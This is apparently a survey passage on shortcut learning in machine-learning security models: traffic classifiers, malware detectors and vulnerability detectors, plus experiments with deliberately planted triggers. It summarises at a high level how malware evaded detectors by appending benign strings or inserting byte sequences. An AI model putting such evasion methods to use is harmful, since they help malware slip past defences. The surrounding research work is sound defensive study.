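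The surrogate tree, which had a fidelity of 0.999, first tested bits from the "time to live" field. The sender sets the field's value, and every router along the way reduces it by one so that lost packets don't circulate forever. The recorded value therefore depends on the sender's operating system and its distance from the recording point. Jacobs and colleagues found that all the attacks in the dataset came from outside the recorded network and all the benign traffic from inside. Most attacks came from a Linux machine that set the value to 64, while one flooding attack came from a Windows machine that set it to 128. Two bits of the field were enough to identify that attack. These bits reflect the layout of the test network, but a real attacker could use any operating system from anywhere.

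Jacobs and colleagues then repeatedly removed the most prominent features and retrained the model, until its only remaining input was the TCP options, a part of the header for optional settings such as timestamps. The F1 score was still 0.990. The dataset had so many interchangeable shortcuts that removing the ones in the first tree barely changed the score.

They also tested the original model on traffic from their university. For about 12 hours they copied all traffic arriving at the campus network before it reached the firewall, and labelled it with alerts from Suricata, a widely used intrusion detection system. The test set contained 1,344 denial-of-service flows, which try to overwhelm a machine; 1,366 port scans, which search a machine for open services; and 1,337 flows without an alert. The model found none of the denial-of-service flows and 14.3% of the port scans. Its average F1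 score was 0.282.

The few port scans that the classifier identified correctly revealed another artefact. Most port scans in the nPrintML data consisted of a single packet, so the classifier could recognise them by the missing second packet. On campus, most scanners sent a second packet to cancel the connection and avoid triggering a common defence.

The campus test differed from the training data in many ways, including the network, the year, the attackers' tools and the labelling method. Suricata can also miss attacks or raise false alarms. Any model trained on one small test network was likely to score low, and Jacobs and colleagues had not expected this one to do well. The port-scan result is more informative than the average because it links a specific failure to a rule in the tree.

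### Kitsune and the volume of traffic

Kitsune, which Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues published in 2018, learns without examples of attacks. It trains a set of small neural networks to reproduce 115 statistics of normal traffic. When traffic is unusual, the networks reproduce its statistics poorly, and the size of the error is the anomaly score.

Jacobs and colleagues examined Kitsune's performance on Mirai, malware that takes over cameras and other connected devices. The traffic recording covers two hours on a network with nine such devices, and the attack begins after 70 minutes. Kitsune's scores reached about 6.9 for benign traffic and 14 for the attack. A surrogate tree with three branches reproduced 94% of the variation in the scores using only the number of packets each device had sent in the last minute and the last 1.5 seconds.

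Mirai produces floods of traffic, so the number of packets is reasonable evidence. But the difference was too large in this recording, where the infected devices scanned their own network so aggressively that the packet rate was about six times the normal rate. Arp and colleagues had already criticised this and shown that a simple statistical threshold did about as well as Kitsune.

To test the tree, Jacobs and colleagues spaced out the scanping packets without changing their order. They made three versions, with the rate capped at between 10 and 90 packets per second. The anomaly scores fell with the rate, down to the range of benign traffic. Unlike in the VPN case, changing the traffic property used in the tree changed the output. The altered recordings also caused some high scores for benign traffic, possibly because all of Kitsune's statistics depend on the packet counts. Jacobs and colleagues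 note that Kitsune may still work well for other attacks, or with more realistic training data.

### ET-BERT, YaTC and other pre-trained models

Since 2022, many researchers have moved to pre-trained models for classifying traffic. They train a model first on large amounts of unlabelled traffic, for example by hiding some bytes and having it fill them in, and then on labelled data for a particular task. Two of the best-known models are ET-BERT and YaTC. According to *Bias in the Shadows* (2026), the developers of both tried to prevent shortcuts by removing fields from the input: YaTC leaves out the Ethernet header and the IP addresses, and ET-BERT leaves out the entire Ethernet and IP headers. The paper objects that these exclusions rest on general assumptions about which fields are shortcuts, and may not suit a given dataset.

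Some of Trustee's developers found an example in Crossmarket, a dataset of mobile-app traffic. In *netFound*, a paper since revised, Beltiukov, Guo and colleagues (2023) noted that all of each app's traffic had been recorded at nearly the same time. TCP options often include a timestamp, which alone could identify the app. The researchers removed the TCP options and tested several models, including their own, netFound. They also repeated the Heartbleed test with attacks that closed the connection.

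| Model | Apps, original data | Apps, no timestamps | Heartbleed, original data | Heartbleed, closed connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 99.82 | 32.83 | 99.99 | 0.00 |
| YaTC | 99.69 | 63.48 | 99.99 | 0.01 |
| Pcap-Encoder | 97.18 | 86.99 | 99.99 | 0.00 |
| netFound | 65.38 | 65.38 | 99.98 | 99.98 |

The app columns show how often the right app was among the model's top ten guesses from 210 apps. Random guessing would score about 5%. The Heartbleed columns show F1 scores multiplied by 100.

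netFound did not lose anything on the app data because it never reads TCP options, but without the timestamps Pcap-Encoder was well ahead of it. On Heartbleed, netFound was the only model in the table that passed. Its developers also belong to the group that designed the corrected Heartbleed test, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

An earlier version of the *netFound* paper included two other models in the Heartbleed test. nPrintML's score fell to zero, but the score of Curtains, a smaller model built for traffic classification, fell only from 99.43 to 86.73. The models therefore did not all depend equally on the open connections, even though they were trained on the same flawed data.

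In *Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (2025), Beltiukov, Guthula and colleagues tested pre-trained models that had not yet learned a labelled task. Such a model turns each flow into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which a classifier can use. They replaced one part of the input with random valid values and measured how similar the new embedding was to the old one, with 1 meaning that the two point in the same direction. For the model YaTC, the embeddings of two different flows had an average similarity of 0.87. Replacing the contents of a flow's packets reduced the similarity between its old and new embeddings to 0.18. Replacing only the TCP sequence and acknowledgement numbers, which make up 5% of the input, reduced it to 0.61.

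A connection's sequence numbers start at a random value, so they carry no information about which app is running. The 0.61 shows that YaTC encodes them strongly, though a classifier trained on the embeddings could still ignore them. netFound's similarity stayed at 0.98 or above whatever the researchers replaced, including the contents. It may capture broader patterns, or it may respond too little to its input. The researchers also assumed that ET-BERT reads no headers, which is hard to reconcile with its loss of 67 points on the app data when the timestamps in the TCP header were removed.

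### Independent audits of encrypted-traffic classifiers

In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) in Turin reached similar conclusions about five pre-trained models, including ET-BERT, YaTC and netFound, by checking how their developers had divided the data. They found that earlier researchers who classified single packets had shuffled them before dividing them into training and test data, so packets from the same connection ended up in both. Because these packets have sequence and acknowledgement numbers that are close together, a model can match a test packet to a connection it saw in training and copy the label.

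Zhao and colleagues kept all the packets of a connection in the same part of the data split. One of their tasks was to identify which of 120 websites a packet came from, using only encrypted traffic. Published accuracies for similar tasks were as high as 98%. With this stricter split, the five models scored between 28.0% (ET-BERT) and 43.7% (TrafficFormer).

Those figures come from retraining the whole model on labelled data. To find out how much the pre-training contributed, the team also kept the pre-trained part fixed and trained only a small classifier on top, which gave accuracies between 1.9% and 29.7%. Pcap-Encoder, which Zhao and colleagues built to read packet headers and ignore encrypted contents, scored 71.0% in this test and 77.3% after full retraining. A much simpler model without pre-training scored higher still.

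The comparison is unfair to YaTC and netFound, which are designed for whole flows. The team filled each model's input with copies of a single packet, five for YaTC and 72 for netFound. netFound's 1.9% result is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on real flows.

The stricter split does not remove every artefact either, since any that all the VPN recordings share would remain. On the VPN dataset, Pcap-Encoder distinguished VPN from non-VPN packets with 99.9% accuracy, about the same as the network that Jacobs and colleagues investigated. Zhao and colleagues mention even stricter options, such as separating the data by user, location or time, but did not use them. They did remove packets unrelated to any application, such as those machines use to find each other on a local network. The removed packets made up 5% of the VPN dataset.

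Most sessions in the dataset also appear to be unencrypted, which is a more basic problem if the aim is to study encrypted traffic. In *SoK: Decoding the Enigma of Encrypted Network Traffic Classifiers*, Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) counted the encrypted sessions in five public datasets. They classed 98.9% of sessions as unencrypted in ISCXVPN2016, 89.3% in a dataset of traffic from Tor, an anonymity network, and 94.7% in one that contains malware traffic. Only the most recent dataset was fully encrypted. The unencrypted share may be overstated for the VPN data, because the script checked only for certain protocols, such as TLS, and a VPN tunnel can use others. Even so, a model trained on the older datasets may have learned from readable text that would be missing from modern traffic.

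The current version of TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, is designed so that encrypted bytes reveal nothing except how many there are. If a classifier performs very well on encrypted contents alone, a leak in the dataset is therefore a more likely explanation than a weakness in the encryption.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues also describe label leakage. When a browser opens a secure connection, it usually sends the website's name unencrypted, and the creators of many datasets used that name to label the traffic. The name generally appears within the first 700 bytes of a session. Several classifiers in their review took at least the first 784 bytes as input without masking the name, so they could predict the label directly from it. Newer systems can encrypt the name, and a classifier that relied on it would then fail.

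Neither audit covers CIC-IDS-2017, so they don't confirm or contradict the Heartbleed and nPrintML findings. But they show that investigators can find serious shortcuts without explaining a model. Zhao and colleagues started from how TCP numbers its data, and Wickramasinghe and colleagues started from protocol standards and a count of sessions. Trustee's advantage is that it can direct attention to an artefact nobody had thought of, such as the missing Ethernet headers.

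### How common the problem is

By January 2025, the group behind Trustee had examined nine models from eight papers. In the editorial *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, which was not peer reviewed, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues reported that none was credible. They call a model credible if it works in new settings and people understand how it makes decisions and can predict when it will fail. They concluded that most published models in networking research do not meet this standard.

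Nine failures out of nine can't support an estimate of the failure rate across the whole field. The group found the papers through an "informal and ad-hoc survey" and considered only models that they could reproduce and that had F1 scores close to 1. Selecting for near-perfect scores probably raised the failure rate, because such scores are more suspicious than average ones. Requiring public data may have raised it too, since public datasets often come from small test networks. The survey didn't cover models that companies train on their own traffic.

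The nine models were also trained on only six datasets. Three used CIC-IDS-2017 and two used Crossmarket, and one artefact in a dataset can spoil every model trained on it. Even nine independent models chosen at random would leave considerable uncertainty. If 72% of all models were flawed, all nine models in a random sample would be flawed about 5% of the time.

The strength of the evidence also varies. In their 2022 paper, Jacobs and colleagues described the problems in three of their seven cases only as "likely" or "potential". One of those three models identifies operating systems, one identifies connected devices, and one adjusts the quality of streamed video. They also wrote that the cases are "in no way representative" of the literature, which is more cautious than the later editorial.

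None of these studies tested Trustee on models known to be sound, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. The people who interpreted the trees had also built the tool and knew they were looking for flaws. In *A NetAI Manifesto (Part I)* (2023), Willinger, Gupta and colleagues suggest that a tree might also reveal a valid strategy new to experts, but they knew of no example in networking. An unfamiliar rule could be either a discovery or a shortcut, and the published cases do not show how to distinguish them.

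Arp and colleagues' review gives a better idea of how common false associations are, because they worked through a fixed set of 30 papers and found them in a fifth. That figure is not directly comparable with the Trustee group's nine out of nine. Arp and colleagues checked for one specific problem, largely from what the papers reported, whereas the Trustee group examined the models themselves and counted any failure to generalise.

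## Investigations of malware and vulnerability classifiers

Investigators of malware and vulnerability detectors have to find out which evidence a model uses and decide whether it is sensible. Evidence from files and source code is harder to judge than a network card's hardware address, which no expert would accept as evidence of a VPN. A missing digital signature or a call to a risky function may correlate with the label only in the dataset used, or it may be a weak but genuine sign of danger.

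### Early inspections of four security models

Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt four neural networks from earlier research and read the explanations of their outputs as a security analyst would. One of them, Mimicus+, labels PDF documents. It receives 135 yes-or-no features of a document's structure and was 99.4% accurate on a dataset of 5,000 malicious and 5,000 benign files. The team used Integrated Gradients to find the most influential features, and counted how many files had each one:

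| Feature | Evidence for | Benign files | Malicious files |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript elements | Malicious | 6.0% | 88.0% |
| Trailer sections | Malicious | 89.3% | 97.7% |
| Average position of pages | Malicious | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Fonts | Benign | 98.4% | 20.8% |

Attackers often use JavaScript in malicious PDFs, so it makes sense for the network to treat JavaScript as evidence of malware. Warnecke and colleagues were still dissatisfied, because an attacker could evade the network by avoiding JavaScript or disguising it. The trailer tells a PDF reader where to find the parts of a document. They saw no connection between trailers and security, and regarded the trailer feature as an artefact.

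Practically every file of both kinds had the feature for the average position of the pages. A feature that is always 1 can't help to separate files, but Integrated Gradients can still attribute importance to it if its baseline value is zero. An expert could easily mistake this effect of the baseline for a shortcut.

A second network, Drebin+, labels Android apps by features such as the permissions they request. For malicious apps, the explanations highlighted the permission to send text messages and a call that reads the country code of the SIM card. Both fit FakeInstaller, a malware family that secretly sends texts to premium-rate numbers. For benign apps, they highlighted the touchscreen, the app's entry in the launcher menu and permission to use the internet, which are common in both classes. Warnecke and colleagues considered this combination an artefact but noted that benignity is hard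 to define. Benign apps lack the specific behaviour that marks malware and have little in common except that they do no harm.

DAMD, the third network, reads an Android app's instructions directly. For every sample of GoldDream, a malware family that records incoming texts and calls, the explanations pointed to the same sequence of instructions in the code that intercepts messages. This is reassuring because intercepting messages is part of what makes GoldDream malicious. However, the shared sequence could also serve as a fingerprint of this one family, and a detector that had memorised such fingerprints would miss new malware.

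The last network, VulDeePecker, labels short pieces of C and C++ code as vulnerable or not. Explanations of its predictions highlighted many semicolons, brackets and equals signs, and Warnecke and colleagues suspected that it had fit its training data too closely. VulDeePecker also cuts each piece of code to 50 tokens (words, numbers and symbols), which can remove the lines an expert would need to find the flaw.

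The team based all these judgements on reading explanations and counting features. They did not alter a suspected artefact, such as the trailers, in isolation to see whether the output changed.

### From compiler traces to certificates

Investigators can vary the evidence in training data by changing which programs are packed. In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) asked whether malware detectors learn what malicious programs do or only how packing alters a file. They used 33,681 packed malicious, 12,647 packed benign and 4,396 unpacked benign programs collected by Aghakhani and colleagues. They built six datasets of 8,792 programs each from these programs, half of them malware, and raised the share of packed programs in the benign half from 0% to 100%.

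For each mix, they trained a model, used Trustee to extract a surrogate tree and listed the features with the highest importance in the tree. They did this five times with different samples. With the help of security experts, they then found each feature in the files, inspected the surrounding bytes and counted how many programs of each kind contained it. Finally, they labelled the feature as behaviour or as an artefact. The main model was TabNet, a neural network for data in tables. These are the features that led its surrogate trees:

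| Unpacked benign | Packed benign | Packed malware | Leading features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,396 | 0 | 4,396 | Compiler trace |
| 3,517 | 879 | 4,396 | Certificate bytes |
| 2,637 | 1,758 | 4,396 | Certificate bytes, then fragments of text |
| 1,758 | 2,637 | 4,396 | Certificate bytes, then fragments of text |
| 879 | 3,517 | 4,396 | Certificate bytes, one web address fragment |
| 0 | 4,396 | 4,396 | Certificate bytes and fragments of text |

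When no benign program was packed, the top feature in four of the five runs was the string "QQSV". It occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 benign programs and fewer than 400 of the malicious ones. Its letters are four machine instructions for storing values in memory, displayed as text. Programs with this string also had a Rich header, a record that Microsoft's build tools leave in a file, so Mohammed and Zhang concluded that the string came from the compiler. Packing removes it from the code.

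Once the benign half included some packed programs, the string separated the classes less well, and byte sequences from digital certificates became the strongest evidence. Software companies sign programs so that users can check where they came from. The signature and its certificates sit at the end of the file, and most of their content doesn't depend on how the code looks. One of the sequences ends in the letters "US", apparently the country code in a name on the certificate. Certificate bytes remained the strongest evidence even when all the programs were packed.

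Mohammed and Zhang repeated the experiment with XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of 500 small decision trees, and found much the same pattern. They concluded that 85–90% of the features Trustee marked as important were unrelated to malicious behaviour. They also argue that models rely on a different artefact when a change in the data weakens the first one.

### How far the packing study supports its conclusion

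The shift from compiler traces to certificates is informative because Mohammed and Zhang changed the training data in a controlled way and the explanations changed with it. But the researchers did not alter any of the features in the trees, so the trees may show the wrong ones, as in the VPN case. To rule this out, someone would have to strip the certificates from benign programs, or add certificate bytes to malware, and run the detector again. The paper also gives no fidelity figures, so readers can't tell how closely the trees matched the models.

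The 85–90% figure is hard to reproduce from the published results. Mohammed and Zhang count sequences of machine instructions as behaviour. In the three mixes for which they print the top three features of every run, 13 of the 45 features are instruction sequences, and these account for about 19% of the listed importance. In the mix where nearly all the benign programs were packed, seven of the 15 features are instruction sequences. The full lists may give a different share.

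The agreement between the two models is also weaker than it looks. For the mix with no packed benign programs, XGBoost and TabNet have the same top five features, with importances identical to three decimal places. Two such different models are very unlikely to produce that result, so one set of figures was probably copied by mistake. The five runs also overlapped, because the dataset has only 4,396 unpacked benign programs and every run of this mix used all of them.

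A further test ran XGBoost three times on EMBER, the predecessor of EMBER2024. In the first run, the surrogate tree used only a measure of the randomness of bytes, which had an importance of 1.0. In the second, it used only whether a program imports GetDC, a Windows function for drawing on the screen. In the third, the number of web addresses had an importance of 0.77. Mohammed and Zhang infer that the detector depends on one feature at a time. But each detector was more than 95% accurate, and checking for GetDC alone seems unlikely to achieve that. The trees may have been poor copies of the detectors, and their fidelity would show whether they were.

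The dataset's most basic limit is that it has no unpacked malware. Aghakhani and colleagues originally had 5,752 malicious programs that showed no sign of packing, but they discarded them all after checking 20 by hand and finding that 18 were packed. As a result, any trace of ordinary unpacked code in the data indicates a benign program. Packing also hides most of what the malware does, so the models had little behaviour to learn from.

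Aghakhani and colleagues wrote a packer that encrypts a program completely, and applied it to all their benign and malicious files. A detector trained on the packed files was still 72.67% accurate, mainly because the malicious files were smaller. When the researchers removed file size and overall randomness and selected the other features afresh, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. A detector cannot use behaviour that its input does not contain, so the results of Mohammed and Zhang do not show what the same models would learn from malware whose code was visible.

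### Are certificates bad evidence?

In one run with packed and unpacked benign programs, the leading certificate sequence appeared in 63% of the benign programs and 4% of the malware. Legitimate companies often sign their software, so this difference probably exists outside the dataset too. A missing certificate may therefore be weak evidence of malware, whether or not it reflects the program's behaviour.

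A valid signature is still risky evidence that a file is benign. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that Stuxnet, Flame and LockerGoga, three well-known pieces of malware, had valid signatures. A detector that looks for certificate bytes is even easier to fool than one that checks signatures, because anyone can copy the bytes into a file.

Aghakhani and colleagues tried a broader version of this attack on a random forest they had trained on a balanced mix of packed and unpacked programs, so that it would not treat packing as a sign of malware. They took 2,494 malicious programs that the model had detected and inserted byte sequences and strings more common in benign programs, without changing what the programs did. After an average of 34 insertions per program, the model classified 2,483 of them as benign. Their experiment was an intervention test of the kind of evidence that Mohammed and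 Zhang found, but it used a different model, and the inserted bytes did not have to come from certificates.

Six years earlier, the same team had also varied the mix of packed programs, measuring errors as well as features. When trained without packed benign programs, the detector raised false alarms on 23.4% of the packed benign programs in the test. Adding them to training reduced that rate but biased the detector against unpacked programs, on which false alarms rose from 3.18% to 16.24% as their share of the training data fell.

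They also trained detectors on programs from eight packing tools and tested them on a ninth. The false alarm rate was below 18% for six of the nine tools, but 44%, 47% and 83% for the other three. The most important features had been traces of .CAB archives, a Microsoft format for compressed files, stored inside the programs. Most packers preserve these traces, which were far more common in benign software. An explanation could have shown an investigator that the detector used the traces, but only the test with an unfamiliar packer showed when the traces would be unreliable.

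### Padding bytes in models that read whole files

Some malware detectors read a file's bytes directly. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) measures how much two such networks, MalConv and BBDNN, rely on three parts of a Windows program that should not matter. These are the padding that compilers leave between sections, the overlay (any data after the last section), and the DOS header, which is there only for compatibility with an older operating system.

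They applied Integrated Gradients to 210 malicious and 210 benign programs, squared the attribution of every byte and calculated each region's share of the total:

| Model and files | Code | Padding | DOS header | Other regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, benign | 54% | 26% | 5% | 16% |
| MalConv, malicious | 51% | 9% | 7% | 33% |
| BBDNN, benign | 48% | 41% | 2% | 9% |
| BBDNN, malicious | 55% | 11% | 3% | 31% |

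The code received the largest share in all four cases, but for benign files BBDNN's share for padding was almost as large. An attacker can usually change padding without affecting the program, so a detector that relies on it is easier to manipulate.

Several features of the experiment make the exact shares uncertain. All the benign files came from one folder of a fresh Windows 11 installation, so they probably share a compiler and a layout that other software lacks. The baseline represented an empty file using a special value that never occurs in real files, so any byte of padding differs from it and can receive credit, even if that byte is zero. Squaring the attributions also gives extra weight to a few bytes with high values. Perasso and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and they did not overwrite the padding to see whether the outputs changed.

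The overlay, where certificates are stored, had a share of zero. MalConv reads only the first megabyte of a file and BBDNN only the first 100 kilobytes. Most of the files were longer than a megabyte, so neither network received the end of those files. The zero share therefore need not conflict with the certificate findings.

### Vulnerability detectors that don't need to understand code

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) re-examined VulDeePecker in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, an earlier and longer version of their review of 30 papers. Its dataset has 39,757 pieces of code, 26% of them labelled vulnerable. Many of the vulnerabilities are buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than the reserved memory can hold. The team noticed that some buffer sizes occurred almost only in code labelled as not vulnerable. For example, 115 of the 116 buffers of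 size 32 were in such code.

Arp and colleagues then used layer-wise relevance propagation to find the ten most important tokens in each piece of code. The placeholder INT1, which stands for a number, was among them in 70.8% of cases, and an opening bracket in 61.1%. Because the numbers were often buffer sizes, they concluded that the network relied on combinations of artefacts.

The buffer sizes are unlikely to be the cause. VulDeePecker replaces every number with a placeholder before the network receives the code, so buffers of 32 and 100 are identical in its input. As Arp and colleagues point out, this also hides whether the data fits, which an expert would need to know. In a second, more convincing experiment, they trained a simple linear model on overlapping groups of three tokens, with no information about where in the code each group occurred. With a false-alarm rate of 2.9%, it found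 96.3% of the vulnerable pieces, compared with 81.8% for VulDeePecker, and it was 18 times smaller. Evidently, a model can do well on this dataset without following how data moves through a program.

The same team did carry out an intervention test on a related task, identifying who wrote a piece of source code. Contestants in a programming competition often paste in personal templates that they don't end up using. When the researchers deleted this unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two attribution methods fell by 48%. After they retrained the methods on cleaned files, accuracy was only 6–7% below the original level. The methods had relied heavily on the templates, but could be trained to use other evidence once the templates were removed.

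Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, went further and removed the order of the code by giving a simple model only the number of times each word occurred in a function. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The table compares the model's F1 scores with the best published ones and with those of a program that labels every function vulnerable. The program's scores follow from the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset.

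| Dataset | Best published model | Word counts only | Every function "vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

On BigVul, word counts came close to the best model, even though blind guessing fails on that task. On Devign, where nearly half the functions are vulnerable, word counts had a slightly lower F1 score than the program that flags everything, so that score is not very informative. The word-count model's accuracy was 63%, against 68% for the best published model. On DiverseVul, word counts were almost useless.

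Risse and colleagues acknowledge that they showed only that a model could score well using word counts or similar shortcuts, not that the published models do so. Words can also carry some legitimate information. A function that calls a memory-copying routine is more likely to have a buffer overflow than one that doesn't, although the routine's name alone can't establish that the call is unsafe.

The labels provide stronger evidence against the high scores on BigVul. Two of the researchers spent more than 150 hours checking 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 from each dataset. Only 39 of the 100 from BigVul were the source of a vulnerability. Most of the others had merely changed in the same update, for instance because a programmer had tidied the formatting. A perfect vulnerability detector would therefore flag only about 39% of the functions labelled vulnerable, and its F1 score could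 not be much higher than 0.56. A model that scores 0.96 must also be reproducing labelling errors.

All 151 correctly labelled functions across the three datasets were vulnerable only because of something outside the function, such as a caller that passes in a zero which the function then divides by. The researchers also examined 90 functions labelled secure and could invent contexts that would make 82 of them vulnerable. An expert would find no conclusive evidence in an explanation for one of these functions, because the model's input does not contain it. Yet 88% of the 81 papers in their survey framed vulnerability detection as a yes-or-no decision about a single function.

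### How common research pitfalls are

These problems are part of a wider pattern. Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten pitfalls. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third person helped resolve disagreements. Every paper had at least three pitfalls. In 90% of the papers, the data did not fully represent the real problem, and in 73% the model had information in training that it would not have in practice. The papers discussed only 22% of the pitfalls the reviewers found.

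False associations were comparatively rare, appearing in 20% of the papers, but the reviewers often couldn't tell whether a paper had them because it included no attempt to explain the model's outputs. When in doubt, the reviewers assumed that a paper was sound, so the real share may be higher.

Arp and colleagues also wrote to 135 of the papers' authors, and 49 of them, from 13 papers, replied. All agreed that their own work might suffer from at least one pitfall. On average, they agreed with 63% of the reviewers' findings. People who agreed with the criticism may have been more willing to answer.

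A newer review, *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), covers all 72 papers on language models and security that the team could find from eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. The team looked for nine pitfalls and found at least one in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained. Work on detecting and repairing vulnerabilities had the highest rate of pitfalls. Five pitfalls each affected more than a fifth of the papers. False associations were not among them, but cutting off inputs that are too long was. About 49% of the vulnerable functions that the team measured exceeded 512 tokens, a common limit, so models with that limit may never receive the faulty line.

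The two reviews used different lists of pitfalls, so comparing their totals does not show whether research has improved. A paper with a pitfall may still describe a detector that works.

### Who decides what counts as sensible evidence

In all these studies, the researchers themselves judged which evidence was sensible and which was spurious, and their criteria differed. Mohammed and Zhang, for example, call "QQSV" a compiler artefact, but the letters stand for four machine instructions, which would have counted as behaviour if they had appeared in the study's list of instruction sequences. Perasso and colleagues treat all attribution to the code section as legitimate, and "QQSV" occurs in that section. Relying on these four bytes could therefore make a detector look worse in the first study and better in the second.

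Instruction sequences can also contain shortcuts. Arp and colleagues repeated their Android experiment, replacing the malware from Chinese stores with malware from Google's store. Recall fell from 96% to 85% for a detector that uses permissions, web addresses and similar features, and from 88% to 73% for one that uses only instruction sequences. Malware in Google's store may be harder to recognise, but the second detector's recall fell even though its features seem to describe behaviour.

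Experts also disagree about packing. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) suggests that obfuscation, the broader practice of disguising code, may itself indicate malware. Aghakhani and colleagues consider a detector that flags packing a failure, because so much legitimate software is packed. How much harm such a detector does depends on the files being scanned. In *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023), only 22% of a large commercial malware collection was packed with known tools, and packing was not as strongly linked to misclassification as one might expect. The 22% excludes custom packers, which malware authors often prefer.

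Compiler traces may even be useful. Aghakhani and colleagues trained a detector on programs as they found them and tested it on programs they had repacked with nine tools. With all the features, it raised false alarms on 43–100% of the benign programs, depending on the tool. With only the Rich header, the rate fell from 75% to 8% for one tool and from 43% to 12% for another. The rate improved only for the five tools that always keep the header. The test files may also have included repacked copies of training programs, whose headers were already in the training data. Still, an expert who rejected all build information as an artefact would have discarded the evidence that was most reliable after repacking.

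Arp and colleagues accept that a false association in one setting can be a valid signal in another. They advise developers to define a detector's purpose in advance and judge its evidence against that purpose. A tool that ranks files for an analyst to review can use a missing certificate as evidence, but one that deletes files automatically needs stronger evidence. Defining the purpose in advance would also make it harder for researchers to call a feature an artefact only after an explanation has revealed it.

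Independent judges would help too. In the study by Risse and colleagues, two security researchers separately judged whether each function was vulnerable. They had the full history of the code and agreed on 82% of the functions. Mohammed and Zhang asked experts what byte sequences meant, which is arguably a harder question, but they report no measure of agreement.

The choice of evidence has practical consequences for a company that sells a detector. Many computer games are packed and obfuscated to prevent cheating, so they resemble malware. Aghakhani and colleagues describe how the antivirus maker Cylance had to choose between false alarms on games and a detector biased towards games. In 2019, researchers found that they could get known malware such as WannaCry past Cylance's detector by appending strings from an online game.

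## Experiments with deliberately planted shortcuts

Mohammed and Zhang could not check their conclusion about certificate bytes against a known answer, because nobody knows exactly which features their detectors used. Every investigation of an existing model has this problem. An experimenter can avoid it by planting a shortcut, such as a small mark added to the training images of one class. The experimenter then knows what the mark is, where it is and which output it should trigger, and can tell whether an explanation has found it. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses hidden triggers for this reason. By training a second model on unmarked data, an experimenter can also measure false alarms, which the studies of Trustee did not do.

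Planting a signal doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), classifiers learned five sounds from recordings with planted backgrounds, such as wind behind birdsong. Removing the background from the test recordings hurt performance for four of the sounds, but made no significant difference for dogs recorded with a clock. The timestamps in Roy and Minu's data improved the tree-based models, but the linear model's macro-F1 stayed at 90.62. Its timestamp weights still averaged about 0.26, compared with up to 5.92 for behavioural features, so someone reading the weights might have reported a shortcut that brought no benefit. An experimenter therefore has to confirm that a model depends on the planted signal before judging the explanations.

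### The hospital tag experiment

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagined an engineer who receives a trained medical model without knowing that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of its X-rays. To test whether explanations would reveal such a shortcut, they used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of development, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of a single class, such as hands from before puberty. They trained a small neural network and a larger one, ResNet-50, and repeated each training run five times from different random starting values.

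They confirmed the dependence with a spurious score. They took images that had no planted signal and that the model did not assign to the marked class, added the signal, and counted how many moved to that class:

score = P(marked class after adding the signal | another class before)

A model counted as dependent on the signal if it scored above 0.85, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

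The team then tested three kinds of explanation: attributions, TCAV and influence functions. The team computed the attributions with simple gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients for 50 noisy copies of an image), Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (which computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network). TCAV measures how sensitive an output is to a concept that the user defines with example images. Influence functions estimate which training images most affected an output.

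To score an attribution, the researchers treated it as a picture and compared it with another picture using an index of visual similarity. Identical pictures score 1. They regarded 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table shows how closely the attributions for tagged images matched an ideal explanation that highlights only the tag:

| Method | Hands: dependent | Hands: sound | Knees: dependent | Knees: sound | Dogs: dependent | Dogs: sound |
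|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The attributions highlighted the tag in models that depended on it, but they highlighted it almost as much in sound models. For the dog photographs, simple gradients matched the tag better in sound models than in those that depended on it. The blurred background was much harder to find, with a match of only 0.13–0.35 across all methods and datasets, even for models that depended on it.

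Another comparison, the "cause-for-concern measure", used images without the tag. The attributions for dependent and sound models had a similarity of 0.64–0.75 with guided backpropagation and 0.32–0.42 with the other methods. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the attributions would not alert anyone to the shortcut. By their own scale, however, the lower figures mean that the attributions differed considerably. That difference is hard to interpret without a figure for how much the attributions of two sound models differ.

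TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested specifically for them, and it raised fewer false alarms than the attributions did. It missed the blur, and its scores for other concepts, such as the finger joints, did not indicate any shortcut. Influence functions identified more training images containing the planted signal, but only if the investigator started with a test image that contained it.

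### What 200 participants concluded

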